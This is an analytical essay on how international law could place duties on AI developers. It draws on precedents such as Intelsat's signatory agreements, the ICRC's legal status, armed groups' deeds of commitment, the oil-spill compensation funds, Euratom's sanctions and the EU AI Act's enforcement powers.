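Comsat's duties were mostly financial. The duty closest to a safety rule concerned rival satellites. A signatory that planned its own system for international public traffic had to give the Assembly all relevant information and consult it first. The Assembly had six months to consider technical compatibility and whether the new system would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", but it could only make a recommendation. Satellites solely for national security were exempt. Intelsat had a tribunal and could expel members, but states did not give the tribunal a firm rule to apply on this subject, which was the most sensitive one.

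Enforcement was quite good for duties that were firm. Disputes between signatories, or between Intelsat and a signatory, had to go to arbitration if they were not settled within a reasonable time. Each side chose one arbitrator, and those two chose a president from a panel of legal experts that the Assembly had selected. The tribunal applied the two agreements and generally accepted principles of law, not the law of the United States or any other country. It could order a signatory to hand over information and decide a case even if one side refused to take part, and its decisions were binding.

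A foreign government did not have the same right to bring a claim. A dispute between a state and another country's signatory could go to arbitration only if both agreed. If France had thought Comsat was breaking the rules, its safest course would have been to persuade Intelsat to bring the case or have its own signatory do so.

Intelsat also had penalties that needed no tribunal. A signatory that was three months late with its capital contribution lost its rights automatically, and after three more months the other signatories could expel it. For other breaches, the Board had to give notice and wait three months before suspending the signatory. A suspended signatory kept all its obligations.

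If a signatory left Intelsat or the others expelled it, the state that had designated it had to take its place, designate another body or leave as well. A signatory that wanted to withdraw needed its government to send the notice. The government could also replace its signatory at any time, and if the state withdrew, its signatory's membership ended automatically. So although Comsat was bound in its own name, the United States could end its participation at any time.

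Comsat had lost its role as Intelsat's manager by 1979. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, under pressure from competitors and with the Cold War over. They kept a small intergovernmental organisation, ITSO, under an amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, to make sure the private company still served poorly connected countries. The company owes this service to ITSO by contract.

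### Would the Intelsat model work for AI?

Hadshar proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. She argues that Intelsat deserves consideration alongside the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, but not that such a project is definitely a good idea. Intelsat was commercially and strategically important, gave allies a real say, and still suited the United States well enough for it to join. It also moved quickly, with interim agreements two years after Congress created Comsat and global satellite coverage five years after that.

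Hadshar acknowledges several differences between AGI and satellites. AGI would have more important military uses, so the United States might be less willing to share it. Governments developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled all the rockets, whereas private companies lead AI development and own most of the chips. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because of TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan and ASML's chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. That would give the allies more bargaining power.

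A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat and includes draft treaty text. A small group of democratic countries would found the project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and training frontier models outside the project would be banned. The author says he is not confident in all the details.

These proposals are mainly about who would build and control AGI, and parts of the Intelsat model are a poor fit for binding companies that already exist. If the United States holds 52% of the votes, and decisions need only a majority, foreign governments cannot enforce anything against an American developer without American agreement. Intelsat also gave its signatories access to the inventions and technical information its work produced, which was a selling point for satellites but could be dangerous for AI.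 One commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology spreading from a multilateral project, and that this alone might make the idea undesirable.

The two-part signature is more promising. States could agree on the main safety rules in a treaty that requires each host state to designate its frontier developers to sign an operating agreement. The developers would then owe duties in their own names to an international body. Disputes would go to compulsory arbitration, and each government would back its developers.

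Some of Intelsat's terms would need to change:

- Each state had one signatory, but the United States has several frontier developers, and leaving one out would give it an advantage over the rest.
- Expulsion hurt because a signatory lost its place in a system it needed. A developer expelled from a safety agreement would lose mainly its obligations, unless membership also brought something valuable, such as access to chips or foreign markets.
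- Votes that rise with use of the system would give the largest developers the most influence over the rules meant to restrain them.

A company must also be willing to sign. Comsat's willingness was never really in doubt, because Congress created it for this purpose. Existing developers have shareholders, competitors and lawyers, and may refuse. A treaty that orders a government to designate a company does not by itself give the government power to make the company sign.

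### The Red Cross, a private association with international status

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the best example of a private body that international law treats as more than private. A group of Geneva citizens founded it in 1863, and it is still a private association under Swiss law. It is separate from the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies and from their international federation.

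The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has not joined the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the treatment of people in war, but states gave it tasks in them. It can visit prisoners of war and civilian detainees, it helps trace missing people, and in a civil war it may offer its services to both sides. States have also given it the legal status to do this work. In 1993 Switzerland signed an international agreement with the ICRC, an association formed under the Swiss civil code. The agreement recognised the ICRC's international legal personality and granted it immunity from lawsuits and protection for its premises and archives. The ICRC has similar agreements with many of the countries where it works, and it has been an observer at the UN General Assembly since 1990.

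The ICRC's most striking privilege comes from the trial at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, or ICTY (1999), of Blagoje Simić and others for crimes in Bosnia. The prosecutor wanted to call a former ICRC employee who was willing to describe what he had seen in the job, and the ICRC objected. According to extracts published by the ICRC, the prosecution saw the issue as whether an outside body could stop a willing witness from testifying.

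The judges held that customary international law, meaning rules that grow from the consistent practice of states, gives the ICRC a right not to have such information disclosed in court. The ICTY's summary describes the right as absolute, so judges may not weigh it even against the interests of justice. The judges started from the ICRC's mandate under the Geneva Conventions, which it cannot carry out unless governments and armed groups trust it to be neutral and discreet. The ICTY also noted that 188 states had ratified the conventions.

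In that decision, Judge David Hunt agreed that the witness should not testify but was not persuaded that the protection should be absolute, so a later ICTY ruling in the same case describes the holding as one by majority. Still, the International Criminal Court, the permanent court that began work in 2002, put special protection for ICRC information in its rules of evidence.

IWPR's *ICTY Issues Landmark Ruling* reports that the same tribunal's appeal judges gave war correspondents only a qualified privilege, which a court can override for a good enough reason. Like the ICRC, correspondents take risks and depend on trust, but no treaty gives them a task. The comparison suggests that usefulness alone doesn't earn a private body the ICRC's level of protection.

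#### A better model for an inspector than for a developer

The ICRC is a private body with legal personality, agreements with states and a recognised role, but it is a poor precedent for developers. States gave it this status to protect its independence from governments and warring parties, and the status consists mostly of privileges. Giving a developer similar privileges would be worse than having no agreement at all, because the developer would be harder to control. It could resist lawsuits from people its models had harmed, keep investigators out of its files, and stop former employees from testifying about safety tests.

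The reasons for trusting the ICRC also don't apply to a developer. The ICRC has no shareholders, doesn't compete with the parties it visits, and gains nothing commercially from what it learns. A developer might sincerely want to make AI safe, but it also wants to sell AI.

The ICRC's position would suit an independent body that inspects developers much better than it would suit the developers themselves. The inspector would need to see unreleased models and trade secrets in several countries. It would also need some protection against developers that sued over an unwelcome report and governments that sought a company's secrets from its files. It could start as a private association and get its powers from a treaty, as the ICRC did. The external auditors that companies promised to hire under September's White House accord depend on the developers for their fees, and the accord gives them no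 international standing.

The inspector should copy only part of the ICRC's confidentiality. The ICRC mostly raises problems in private with the authorities responsible, because it may lose access to prisoners if it speaks publicly. An AI inspector bound by the same practice could discover a dangerous model and be unable to tell the governments relying on its inspections. Its mandate should allow it to protect trade secrets but require it to report breaches to every state party. A court should also be able to obtain its evidence in a serious case, which would make its privilege closer to a war correspondent's.

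Building the necessary trust might take a long time. The ICRC had existed for more than eighty years when states adopted the 1949 Geneva Conventions. States would have to accept an AI inspector much faster, and some would suspect it of spying.

### Should companies have a place at all?

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection AI, argued for including technology companies. They reasoned that these companies control the models, the computing power and the expertise, so rules that governments write without them may not work. Bremmer and Suleyman did not claim that the companies had democratic legitimacy, and they wanted states to keep the final say and guard against companies bending the rules in their own favour. Suleyman had an interest in a seat for companies like his, but that doesn't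 make the point about expertise wrong.

José Alvarez, a professor of international law, had already warned against the legal status that might come with such a seat. In *Are Corporations "Subjects" of International Law?* (2011), he called the debate over whether companies are subjects "at best a distraction" and thought that saying they are could be "a very bad idea". He was responding mainly to American human rights lawyers, who favored treating companies as subjects because it helped victims of atrocities sue them in US courts, a route the Supreme Court later narrowed.

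Alvarez worried that lawyers would first decide that a company is an international person and then infer what rights it must have. He cited *Citizens United* as a warning. In that 2010 decision, the US Supreme Court held that the government may not limit companies' independent spending on elections. The Court did not base that freedom on any showing that companies needed it for a particular public purpose. Something similar could happen internationally, where foreign investors can already sue governments but the people those investors harm often have no equivalent remedy. In the article's abstract, Alvarez prefers to call companies "participants", which describes what they do without settling what they are entitled to.

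Julian Arato, another international lawyer, raised a related objection in *Corporations as Lawmakers* (2015). Investment treaties can protect a company's contract with a government even if the government later changes its own law. In Arato's view, this gives companies the power to make law together with states, although nobody elected them and states did not always intend to grant that power. An AI developer could similarly sign a safety agreement and then use it against a government that wanted stricter rules, for example by arguing that it had agreed to thirty days of testing and could not be required to do sixty.

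Drafters can address much of this in the agreement itself. It could provide that a company that signs takes on duties but gains no rights against states, except a fair hearing before a penalty, and that states may tighten the rules without the company's consent. This is consistent with the 1949 opinion, which tied a body's rights and duties to its functions instead of granting them all together. It also addresses Alvarez's main objection, because nobody would have to decide whether companies are subjects of international law in general. Comsat had duties, votes and a right to arbitrate for almost thirty years without acquiring the other powers of a state.

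Companies would also still influence a treaty they couldn't sign. Alvarez lists many ways they already take part in international law. They sit on government delegations, help set telecommunications standards, and are behind many of the trade disputes that governments bring. If developers are going to shape a safety treaty anyway, it's better for them to do so openly and take on obligations under it.

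The remaining objection is that a company whose signature is required can refuse to sign or demand weaker terms in return, whereas states can make a treaty among themselves without asking any company. The largest developers would have the most bargaining power. Intelsat's design reduces this problem if the states settle the safety rules first and show the companies only the finished text. A developer could then only choose whether to sign, and governments that control its chips, contracts or customers could penalize it for refusing.

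## How armed groups take on obligations without signing treaties

Since 1949, treaties between states have placed duties on rebel armies that cannot join those treaties. Armed groups are poorly suited to legal obligations because their governments usually treat them as criminals and they have little that a court could seize. Lawyers have still had to work out how a private organisation can owe duties under a treaty between states, and whether its own signature has any further legal effect.

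### Common Article 3

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 mostly deal with wars between states. Article 3 is the same in all four, so lawyers call it Common Article 3. It covers conflicts in which at least one side is not a state. In these conflicts, "each Party to the conflict shall be bound to apply, as a minimum," a short list of rules. Each side must humanely treat people who are not fighting or have stopped, and must care for the wounded. It may not murder or torture these people, take them hostage, or sentence them without a proper trial.

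In the Geneva Conventions, a "High Contracting Party" is a state that has joined. Common Article 3 binds each "Party to the conflict", a broader term that includes a rebel group organised enough to fight a war. The group therefore has the same duties under the article as the government it is fighting. ICRC's *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016) describes the article as the only provision that binds worldwide and governs all armed conflicts that are not between states, because every state has ratified the conventions. Additional Protocol II of 1977 added more detailed rules, but fewer states have joined it and it covers fewer conflicts.

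This is a direct obligation in Vázquez's sense, but international courts enforce it only against individuals. The International Criminal Court can try a commander for taking hostages, but not the group.

### Why the rules bind a group that never agreed to them

Lawyers agree that Common Article 3 binds armed groups, but they disagree about why.

One common explanation is that a state's consent binds everyone on its territory, including people who later rebel. On this view, every armed group is bound from its first day and cannot opt out. But if the treaty binds rebels only through national law, the government could change their duties by amending that law during the war. That would conflict with the principle that humanitarian law applies equally to each side, which Jacques (2025) examines in *Equality of belligerents between States and armed groups*. Defenders of this view reply that states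 can also use a treaty to impose duties on people directly, as they do for war crimes.

Others rely on customary law. The ICRC's later commentary treats Common Article 3 as custom that binds all parties, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *International Committee of the Red Cross; Commentary of 2020*. Custom is useful where a state has not ratified a treaty, which matters for the 1977 rules but not for Common Article 3. But armed groups have little say in making custom, so calling a rule customary does little to explain why it applies to them.

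Under a third theory, a group that controls territory, taxes people and runs courts is acting as a government, so it should take on a government's obligations. This fits many modern conflicts. *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025* (Bamber-Zryd, 2025) reports that 204 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest. But Common Article 3 does not require a group to control territory, and the theory would excuse a small group that takes hostages but controls no territory.

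An armed group's own consent is the weakest explanation of why it has these obligations, though consent is the most intuitive basis for a duty. If the obligations depended on consent, a group could escape them by refusing. Consent probably does more to explain why groups comply, since commanders may take a rule more seriously if they have discussed it and signed it.

For AI, the theory based on state consent is the most useful. States could write a treaty article that binds "each developer" of models above some threshold, and their consent would cover the companies on their territory. A developer in a state that did not join would have no such duty, and there is no settled custom on AI safety that would bind it instead.

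### Duties without the power to make treaties

In July 1999 the government of Sierra Leone signed a peace agreement in Lomé with the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel group notorious for cutting off civilians' limbs. Several foreign governments and international organisations signed as "moral guarantors". The agreement included an amnesty, but the UN's representative added that it would not cover the gravest international crimes. Fighting resumed, and in 2002 Sierra Leone and the UN agreed to create a Special Court.

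Two of the accused, Morris Kallon and Brima Kamara, argued that the Lomé agreement was binding under international law and that its amnesty therefore protected them from trial. The judges rejected this in March 2004. They accepted that humanitarian law binds rebels, but held that this did not give the group the capacity to make a treaty, and that the guarantors' signatures did not make the agreement a treaty. It was an agreement under national law, and breaking it would not breach international law. The judges added that a national amnesty could not in any case stop an international court from trying international crimes.

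Antonio Cassese, the first president of the Yugoslavia tribunal, criticised the decision. He thought rebels who control territory can make binding international agreements, and in 2005 a UN commission he chaired reached the same view about two groups in Darfur. The issue remains open, but someone drafting an AI agreement should plan for the stricter answer, under which a developer's safety pledge would not become a treaty just because foreign ministers witnessed the signing.

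### How a group can give its own consent

Common Article 3 encourages the two sides to make special agreements that bring more of the conventions into force between them. In May 1992, for example, the warring parties in Bosnia met under ICRC auspices and agreed to apply many of the rules for wars between states. Each side's counterparty is then its enemy, which has a strong interest in complaining about breaches, although *Kallon and Kamara* leaves the legal force of such agreements in some doubt. Governments are often reluctant to sign because it can look like recognition. To reassure them, the article provides that its application does not affect either side's legal status.

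Article 96(3) of Additional Protocol I, another treaty of 1977, comes closer to letting a group join. It applies to peoples fighting colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime. An authority representing such a people can send a declaration to Switzerland, which keeps the treaty's official records as its depositary. The Geneva Conventions and the protocol then apply to the conflict at once, and the authority has the same rights and obligations under them as a state party.

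The enemy state must already be a party to the protocol, as Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, notes. The African National Congress promised in 1980 to follow the same rules, but South Africa had not joined. The first declaration Switzerland accepted under the article came on 23 June 2015, when the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, undertook to apply the conventions and the protocol in its conflict with Morocco. Three days later, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2015) informed the other states that the declaration had taken effect. Morocco objected. The notice gave no legal reasoning, which perplexed a contributor to OUPblog (2018) enough that he filed a freedom of information request.

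The clause had gone unused for 38 years, partly because accepting a declaration implies that the state the group is fighting is a colonial or occupying power. An AI treaty could use the same method without accusing any state of wrongdoing. Any developer could accept the treaty's duties by sending a declaration to the depositary, so states would not have to negotiate with each company. States would probably want to leave out the provision that gives the declaring party the same rights as a state.

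### Geneva Call's deeds of commitment

An armed group often has no government willing to sign an agreement with it. Since 2000, Geneva Call has offered these groups a deed of commitment, a unilateral written pledge that the group lodges with a neutral body. The five standard deeds cover anti-personnel mines, children, sexual violence, health care and starvation.

Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* describes how an armed group signs a deed. The group must have a clear chain of command, give Geneva Call's staff unimpeded access to its territory, and accept the text as it stands. Its political and military leaders sign, Geneva Call countersigns as a witness, and the government of the Canton of Geneva signs as custodian and keeps the deed in its archives. The canton takes on no legal obligation, and the group's legal status does not change. Groups usually sign after years of discussion.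 One Congolese group that signed in 2024 had worked with Geneva Call for five years and had already released 35 children, according to Africanews' *Two armed groups in the DR Congo pledge to better protect civilians* (2024).

The deeds are much more precise than most promises by AI developers. The mine deed (Geneva Call, 2023) defines the weapon by how it works, so it also covers anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off. It prohibits use, production, stockpiling and transfer "under any circumstances". The group must allow inspections wherever there may be mines, issue orders to its fighters, and discipline those who disobey. The group also accepts that Geneva Call may publicise any non-compliance. A separate plan sets dates for each step.

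The consequences of a breach are weaker. Geneva Call investigates, raises the matter privately with the group's leaders and urges them to correct it. It would consider suspending dialogue, reporting the violations publicly or repudiating the deed only in the most serious cases. It says this has never happened.

More than 60 groups had signed at least one deed by January 2019, according to Geneva Call's *About us*. Geneva Call's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the organisation dealt with 186 groups that year, and lists 15 new written commitments and nine comprehensive compliance reviews, in addition to routine monitoring. At least eight of the new commitments were unilateral declarations, a simpler form that can be a first step towards a deed. Geneva Call also depends on governments to tolerate its work. Colombia has not authorised it to deal directly with armed groups, so it works with civilians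 there.

Commitments by armed groups have worked best when an inspector can count what they cover. The Polisario Front, which signed the mine deed in 2005, destroyed its last 2,485 stockpiled mines in January 2019, bringing the total it had destroyed to 20,493. Checking whether a group has kept a promise not to use child soldiers is much harder.

### Child soldiers in the Syrian Kurdish forces

On 5 June 2014 the People's Protection Units (YPG), the main Kurdish force in northern Syria, signed the deed on children and pledged to demobilise all fighters under 18 within a month. A month later it released 149 children. A year on, Human Rights Watch's *Syria* (2015) listed 59 children who had allegedly joined the YPG or its female branch, the YPJ, since July 2014, and confirmed seven of these cases with relatives. The YPG admitted "some individual cases" and said it had expelled three officers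 and demoted four.

Human Rights Watch also found that the YPG had entered a reservation allowing it to keep recruiting 16- and 17-year-olds for non-military roles. The reservation is hard to reconcile with Geneva Call's statement that nobody can modify a deed.

Geneva Call sent its sixth monitoring team that November. Its *A report from inside Syria* (2015) says that the commanders again admitted the problem and announced a committee to inspect camps and punish officers. They explained that central orders were hard to enforce because each battalion commander did his own recruiting. This raises the question of how well the group had met the chain-of-command condition. By then the YPG and YPJ reported that they had demobilised 214 children under 16 and taken another 49 off active service.

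The improvement did not last. Arab News' *YPG ‘recruiting displaced children from camps’* (2018) reported that the UN had since found 224 cases of recruitment by these forces, nearly five times the number for 2016. In June 2026, twelve years after signing the deed, the YPG and YPJ were still on the UN's list of parties that recruit children. The deed got inspectors in, got many children out, and gave critics a specific promise to cite, but it gave no one the power to make the group stop.

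### The UN's list

The UN's system for protecting children in war applies to armed groups whether or not they volunteer. Every year the Secretary-General reports to the Security Council and lists the parties that commit grave violations. According to Security Council Report (2026), a research organisation that follows the council, five kinds of violation can put a party on the list: recruiting or using children, killing or maiming them, sexual violence, abduction, and attacks on schools or hospitals. The United Nations' *Children and armed conflict* (2026) has 67 entries for armed groups and nine for state forces. A few of the armed groups appear under several countries.

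A listed party can sign an action plan with the UN that sets deadlines for steps such as ordering commanders to stop recruiting children, releasing those already recruited, checking recruits' ages and opening camps to inspectors. The UN removes the party from the list only after verifying that it has carried out the plan. The MRM Toolkit, a guide for the UN's monitors, also requires the violations to have ended.

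According to the United Nations, government forces have signed 11 action plans and armed groups have signed 27. Twelve parties, nine of them armed groups, have complied fully and left the list. Some of the other signatories no longer exist. Of the list's 67 entries for armed groups in 2026, only 15 are marked as having an action plan or similar commitment. The UN removed two groups that year, but one had dissolved and the other had joined Somalia's security forces.

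Parties can also receive a warning before they are listed. The 2026 report warned that Haiti's police should be listed if they killed and maimed as many children again. A party that leaves the list can also be put back on it. Sudan's armed forces left in 2018 after completing a plan on recruitment, and they are now listed for killing children and attacking schools or hospitals.

The list's main weakness is that political pressure can keep parties off it. In 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen from the list and acknowledged doing so under threat of funding cuts to UN programmes. Daily Sabah reported that an expert panel later found at least eight parties, six of them government forces, that had killed or maimed more than 100 children in a year between 2010 and 2020 without being listed. A list that spares the powerful would be of little use for AI, because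 the developers that matter most are among the richest companies in the world.

### When do groups comply?

The political scientist Hyeran Jo compared rebel groups in *Compliant Rebels* (2015) and found that those seeking legitimacy were more likely to follow humanitarian law. These groups tended to have political wings, want their own state, or rely on supporters who cared about human rights. Jeremy Weinstein's *Inside Rebellion* (2007) found that groups with easy money from minerals or foreign sponsors attracted opportunists and abused civilians more, while groups that needed civilians' help had to treat them better.

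In research on the UN's list, Security Council Report (2017) similarly concluded that the tools can work in the right political environment, and that some parties complied because they wanted to get off the list. The right environment is hard to identify in advance, but one clue is that none of the nine armed groups that succeeded was fighting an all-out war against its government when it left the list. Five were from Côte d'Ivoire, where a peace deal followed their plans. Nepal's Maoists had already made peace, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines was in a peace process, and the groups from Nigeria and Sri Lanka were on the government's side.

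It is hard to tell how much the list achieved, because a group gives up child soldiers more easily once it needs fewer soldiers. Developers may behave similarly, since a promise to delay a dangerous model is easiest to keep when no competitor is close behind, which is also when the promise is least needed.

### Could a developer sign a deed?

A frontier developer could lodge a deed with an independent body on much the same terms. The body would write one text for all companies and refuse reservations. It would accept a developer only if the developer's board could bind the whole corporate group and inspectors could see unreleased models. The deed would set dates and let the body publish its findings. This would improve on September's White House accord, under which reports go to the company's own board.

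A public list would put pressure on developers that refused to sign. It could name any company that released a frontier model without an outside evaluation and state what the company had to do to be removed. Customers, insurers and government buyers could then decide for themselves whether to deal with that company. To avoid the UN's problem in 2016, the body keeping the list would need funding that no developer or single government could withdraw.

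The analogy is weakest on the underlying law, because an armed group that abandons its deed must still obey Common Article 3, while a developer that withdrew from a deed might have no international duty left. International law sometimes holds states to unilateral promises, as the International Court of Justice held France to its statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests in 1974, but no established rule does the same to companies. A developer's deed should therefore at least require a long notice period for withdrawal and keep its duties in force for models already released.

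Armed groups and AI developers also have different reasons to sign. Many armed groups sign because they hope to be treated as a government one day, and a ceremony in Geneva brings them a little closer to that. A developer already has legal status and access to ministers, so it might sign instead for the publicity or to discourage stricter regulation. But being listed publicly as a violator could hurt a developer more than it hurts most armed groups, because its customers, investors and employees can leave.

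A developer also has assets, owners and a functioning host state. A court can fine it, freeze its money or order it to stop, and shareholders can replace its managers. Geneva Call relies on persuasion largely because it has no stronger means of pressure on a group at war with its own government. If the host state is willing to regulate, a statute would work much better than a deed of commitment. A deed is more useful to foreign governments when the host state won't act, but even then they should ask the company for a contract with money at stake.

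## Treaties that place duties directly on companies

Under a few treaties, an international body can bill a company, inspect its premises, fine it, or put someone else in charge of it. This goes further than the law on armed groups, because no international court can enforce Common Article 3 against an armed group itself.

### The Danzig railway officials

The main authority for such treaties is *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig* (1928), an advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice about railway officials. Danzig (now Gdańsk) became a Free City under the League of Nations after the First World War, and Poland took over its railways in December 1921. The two governments had signed an agreement on the terms for officials who moved into Polish service. Danzig thought these officials could sue the Polish railway administration for money due under the agreement. Poland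 replied that an international agreement creates rights and obligations only between governments, that it had never put this one into Polish law, and that it was answerable only to Danzig for any breach.

The court accepted Poland's general rule that a treaty between governments does not by itself give private people rights or duties. Even so, it decided for Danzig that the officials could sue. It reasoned that governments may intend an agreement to adopt "definite rules creating individual rights and obligations" that national courts can enforce. The court looked for this intention in the agreement's text and in how the two governments had applied it. Several provisions were specific enough to support a claim for money. Another required the agreement to be amended before different Polish disciplinary rules could apply to the officials, which would have been unnecessary if Polish law alone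 governed them.

The opinion gives only limited support for binding companies, because the case was about claims by individuals against a state railway and the court did not have to decide whether a treaty could impose a duty on a private business. The court also expected national courts to handle enforcement. The opinion is still a useful guide for drafting. An AI treaty meant to bind companies should use the wording "each developer shall" instead of "each party shall ensure", state that the duty applies without further legislation, and name the court that will hear claims. Britain and some other countries would still need to pass an act first.

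### Oil spills and the companies that pay for them

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and caused what was then the world's worst oil spill. States responded with a 1969 convention on shipowners' liability and a 1971 convention that created an international compensation fund. Tanker owners had a private scheme running before either took effect. The versions of the conventions now in use date from 1992.

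Under the liability convention, a tanker's owner is liable for pollution damage even without proof of fault, with only a few exceptions, such as acts of war and sabotage by a third party. A ship that carries more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. States must also require insurance from foreign tankers that use their ports, including those registered in countries outside the convention. Victims sue in the country where the damage happened, and courts in the other member countries must generally recognise the judgment.

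In return, the convention caps shipowners' liability, at about 90 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $125 million, for the largest tankers. An owner loses the cap only by causing the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. Victims also cannot normally sue the crew, the ship's manager or the company that chartered the ship.

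The fund pays when the damage exceeds the owner's cap, or when the owner and insurer cannot pay. It can bring total compensation for one spill to 203 million special drawing rights, or 750 million in states that belong to a supplementary fund. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tons of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year, and each must contribute in proportion to the amount it received. A company can't avoid the threshold by dividing its deliveries among subsidiaries, because the convention adds together the amounts that associated companies receive in the same country.

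Governments report the companies' names and tonnages, the fund's assembly of member states sets the levy, and the fund bills each company. A company that pays late owes interest. If it still doesn't pay, the fund's director must act to recover the debt, although the assembly can drop the matter if the company is plainly insolvent. The member state must make sure that companies meet their obligations, with penalties if necessary, but it doesn't have to pay their debts unless it has volunteered to. It is liable if its failure to report causes the fund a loss. Some governments have left reports outstanding for years.

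By Vázquez's reasoning about airlines, the shipowner's liability is an indirect obligation. The levy comes closer to a direct obligation because the creditor is an international body that can sue the company in its own name, though only in a national court.

A similar arrangement could work for AI. Developers would carry insurance and be liable for serious harm even without proof of fault, and companies that used very large amounts of computing power would pay into a fund. The treaty could use computing power as its measure, much as the convention uses tons of oil. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers favour computing power as a basis for regulation because it can be detected and measured, and access to it can be restricted. The oil fund's rule on associated companies would also be useful, since a developer could otherwise spread its computing among affiliates to avoid contributing.

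An AI treaty modelled on the oil-spill liability conventions would mainly settle who pays after an accident. The rules for building and operating tankers safely are in other treaties, which work through national law. Insurers can also price an oil spill, but nobody knows what an AI catastrophe would cost, and a large enough one would make a compensation fund useless. Developers would ask for a cap on liability like the shipowners', and if they got one, they would have less reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

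The United States never joined the oil conventions and relies on its own Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Countries have also struggled to extend the design to other cargo. They adopted a similar convention for chemicals and other hazardous substances in 1996, but it was still not in force almost thirty years later.

### Euratom can take over the running of a nuclear company

Six European countries created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, by a treaty they signed in 1957. Part of its job is to prevent the diversion of civil nuclear material to other uses. The treaty places the duties on "persons or undertakings", so they apply to companies as well as governments. Anyone who operates a plant that uses nuclear material must describe it to the European Commission, keep records of the material and admit the Commission's inspectors. If a company refuses to let inspectors in, the Commission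 can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and in an emergency it can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

Article 83 lists four sanctions for companies that break these rules, in order of severity:

1. a warning;
2. the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
3. up to four months under the administration of a person or board chosen jointly by the Commission and the company's government;
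4. the removal of some or all of its nuclear material.

The Commission used the third sanction in August 1990, when it placed Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany, under administration for four months. The company had sent uranium to the United States without accounting for it properly under Euratom's rules. It challenged the decision at the Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in January 1993.

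This satisfies Vázquez's clearest test for a direct obligation. An international body punished the company itself under rules in a treaty, and the company could defend itself in an international court without its government acting for it. The Commission has rarely used these powers. Its later cases include a 2006 warning to the operator of Britain's Sellafield site for poor record-keeping.

Temporary administration would suit AI quite well. A developer could pay a fine and carry on with a dangerous training run, whereas an administrator could stop the run without closing the company or cutting off its customers. The equivalent of removing nuclear material would be taking away a developer's chips or its access to rented computing power. This would be harder to arrange because the Euratom treaty gives the Community formal ownership of the most sensitive nuclear material, while AI chips belong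 to private companies.

Euratom's members also kept some control. The government can delay the most intrusive sanction because it has to agree on who will run the company. A company's appeal normally suspends a sanction until the court rules, unless the court orders otherwise, so an AI developer could finish a three-month training run before the sanction took effect. Materials for defence are exempt. An AI treaty would probably need a similar exemption to attract any military power, and developers that sell to armed forces would then try to classify as much of their work as possible as defence work.

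### How the EU regulates AI developers

The EU's AI Act is a regulation adopted under powers that treaties give the EU, not a treaty itself. It applies in every member state without national legislation. The act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so American developers have duties under it even though the United States had no vote on it.

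All these providers must keep technical documentation, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. The safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking.

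#### The code of practice

These duties are broad, so the act provides for a code of practice that sets out how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

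Signing the code has more legal effect than signing the White House accord, because the code is tied to a law. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act, and the Commission must take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. Meta refused to sign, but it has the same legal duties as OpenAI and must show in some other way that it meets them.

#### From a request to a fine

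The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office has been able to take these steps:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. Under Article 92, if the information is insufficient or there is a possible systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
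3. Under Article 93, it can request measures to comply with the act or reduce a serious risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that broke the act intentionally or negligently, gave misleading information, refused access or ignored a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

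The provider can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Whether a 3% fine would deter a very rich developer is uncertain, but it is far more than California can impose for violating SB 53.

Article 93 also allows the Commission to turn a company's promise into a legal duty. Before it requests a measure, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a developer might offer to have an external auditor test its containment measures by a certain date, a promise much like those in the White House accord. Once the Commission made that commitment binding, the developer could no longer withdraw it on its own.

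European competition law has a similar procedure. Microsoft promised to show Windows users a choice of web browsers, and the European Commission made the promise binding. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for leaving the choice screen out of a Windows update for over a year.

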